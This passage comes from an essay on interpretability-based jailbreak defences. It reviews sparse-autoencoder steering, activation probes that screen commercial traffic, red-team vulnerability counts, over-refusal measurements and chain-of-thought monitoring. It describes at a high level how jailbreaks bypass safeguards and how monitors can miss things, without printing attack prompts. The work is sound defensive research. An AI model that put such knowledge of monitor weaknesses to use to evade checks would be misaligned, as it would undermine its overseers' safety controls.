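Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested a defence much more thoroughly, on four models and 13 attacks. They compared a model's activations on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. They then used a statistical test to find the sparse autoencoder features whose strength consistently differed between the two cases. While the model ran, they shifted those features back by the average difference.

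They learned the features from 2,020 pairs of prompts covering five attacks, so most of the attacks in the test were new to the defence. A safety score of 100 means the replies contained nothing harmful. They also measured how much the defence lowered exam performance, instruction-following and fluency, and the table shows the safest steering setting that lowered none of these by more than ten points. The reminder is a short text telling the model to behave responsibly, and the filter is OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate service that checks the prompt for harmful content.

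| Model | No defence | Reminder | Steering | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

Steering did better than the reminder on three models but worse on Llama. It also lowered instruction-following by 7 to 9 points, while the reminder had almost no effect on it. The filter had the best score on every model, but the comparison favours it because Assogba and colleagues gave it the undefended model's scores for ordinary use, so any harmless prompts it blocked don't count against it.

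Steering can protect a model better than the filter if a developer accepts larger losses. Against an attack that revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies, Llama scored 17 without a defence, 36 with the filter, 32 with steering under the ten-point limit and 67 with steering under a 25-point limit. With no limit, steering raised all four models to about 99 on the other attacks, but their fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100, so a model can score as very safe while writing gibberish.

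The researchers also checked for unnecessary refusals on about 16,000 prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke them. As safety rose, the rate at which the models answered these prompts fell more slowly than their fluency or instruction-following.

Under the ten-point limit, steering with the autoencoders' features scored higher than similar steering without an autoencoder, by 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B and up to 13.1 on Qwen. But the features explain little about the jailbreaks. The labels of the 25 highest-ranked features in Llama mention musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. All 25 were weaker when a jailbreak surrounded the request, and 19 were never active in those prompts, which suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features. This doesn't show what those features do, and Assogba and colleagues say that interpreting them as mechanisms remains difficult.

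They also compared 13 autoencoders and found that those that reproduced the activations more accurately were not consistently better for steering. A high share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is in practice, at least among those of reasonable quality. Assogba and colleagues warn that others could use similar methods to bring out harmful behaviour.

### Probes that screen real traffic

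Anthropic has tested activation probes on the traffic of a commercial model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe computes a running score from the model's activations as the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

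In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which would mean 500 refusals per million queries.

The system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of queries. That figure is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, and we can't work out from it how many of the flags were mistakes. If ten queries in that million were real attacks and the system caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

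The baseline is an earlier version with two separate classifiers and no probe. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic flagged |
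|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Two classifiers, no probe | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little extra compute, because it reuses activations the model already computes. The system with the probe flagged slightly more traffic than the one without it. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but this is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, we would expect 3.7 in that many attempts. If vulnerabilities turned up independently at that rate, we would still see one or none about 12% of the time.

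A more controlled test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe caught almost as many attacks as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than a smaller classifier, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, and the scores in the first pair were less closely correlated. The probe therefore seems to pick up information in the activations that a classifier reading the text misses.

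This is a practical success, but it explains very little about how any jailbreak works. Researchers can even predict how well a probe will perform without knowing what it detects. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes for six tasks, including recognising harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They found that a probe's error, defined as 1 minus its AUROC, varied systematically with the model's size and the number of labelled examples. Formulas fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

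*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes the same distinction for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The study used hints from a supposed authority that pushed a model towards a particular answer. Seven activation-patching tests failed to find a stable, compact place in the model where the hint took effect. A monitor may still notice that the model followed the hint, but that doesn't show that anyone understands how the hint worked.

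### Does control show understanding?

Probes only read activations, so their success isn't strong evidence about causes. An explanation that lets someone change the model's behaviour seems more convincing. For example, if a proposed mechanism implies that an unusual change to a prompt will strengthen a jailbreak, and it does, that result supports the explanation because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

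When a change based on an explanation works, how strongly that supports the explanation depends on how often such changes work anyway. Suppose the change has an 80% chance of working if the explanation is right, and is no better than a guess if it is wrong. If only 5% of plausible changes work, success is 16 times as likely when the explanation is right. If 60% work, success is only 1.3 times as likely, and we have learned very little. People often find jailbreaks by trial and error, so one improved jailbreak is weak evidence unless we know this background rate.

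The same problem affects changes to the model's internals. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of the prompt, copied in each layer's activations from a normal run and measured how far this restored the right answer. They then changed the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer, and repeated this for other layers.

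Locating a fact did little to show where to edit it. Edits did not work best in the layers that restored the right answer. In the layer that the editing method uses by default, the correlation between restoring the answer and editing successfully was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the location of each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

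This result is partly due to how well the editing method works. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the location to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more unexplained, yet the location still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

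One suggestion is that many layers could store a fact, although only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the model stored in another. On this view, the method for locating facts may accurately show where a fact is stored without showing where best to change it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports an even clearer case. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, and steering those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that steering 16 random heads was much less effective, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

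They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but so did many of the edits to random heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked equally well. The probes had not ranked any of those five heads highly. The original difference had come from the steering method, which suited heads that a probe could read. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits are little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located.

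Their edits were trained, so they may have added a new way of being truthful instead of changing the model's existing one. A simple ablation can't add as much, so it may be better evidence. Even so, their result is a reason for caution about any explanation that relies on finding an intervention that works, including the strong steering behind the Karpathy and bleach explanations.

Failure to control a behaviour by editing the part of the model that an explanation identifies is also weak evidence against that explanation. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined how models produce plus and minus signs in mathematics. Several layers write the sign, so an edit at the right place may do nothing because the layers it misses can compensate.

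*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a more mixed result. It located the causes of failures in AI agents using records of when people had to step in. Across five model families, editing the models at those locations produced only one stable success, which the researchers replicated. None of the low-compute measurements they tested could predict whether editing a given model would work better than ordinary further training. Locating a cause can therefore help repair a model, but nobody yet knows how to predict when it will.

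### A fair comparison with blind search

Researchers could test whether an explanation adds anything by giving three teams the same model and the same number of attempts to change its behaviour. One team would have the explanation, and another would have only prompts and replies. The third would have a false but equally plausible-sounding explanation, in case having any definite idea makes people search better. The quiz app would be a suitable target, because a better way of getting quiz answers out of it wouldn't endanger anyone.

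Each team would predict the result of every change before trying it, including changes that should have no effect. Suppose each team makes 20 changes that it expects to work. If 12 succeed with the real explanation and 11 with the false one, the real explanation has added almost nothing. If only 2 succeed with the false one, the real explanation has captured something about the model that the other teams lacked. For changes to the model's internals, researchers should search just as hard for the best intervention at random places, as Wang and Veitch did.

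Chen and Lindsey predicted that the model would refuse a harmless question about detection. Their prediction comes closer to this standard than the improved jailbreak does, but they had no competing team to compare against.

### What assurance requires

An explanation could do best in this comparison and still be too incomplete for assurance, because the teams choose which changes to try. For example, participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme made about 569,000 attempts against the classifier system without a probe, and none found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An assessor who had seen only the programme's result would have been too confident.

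For the same reason, an assessor needs to know which kinds of attack the researchers tried, and how often the explanation failed to account for the result. A list of successful interventions doesn't provide this. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, reports that steering and editing often have unpredictable side effects on other tasks. Fixing one jailbreak could therefore create a weakness that the original explanation doesn't cover.

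An explanation can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that the circuits for a task shift when developers train a model further, so an explanation made before that training is a poor guide to the model afterwards. An attacker can test whether an attack based on the old explanation still works, but an assessor would have to repeat the analysis on the new version before relying on the explanation.
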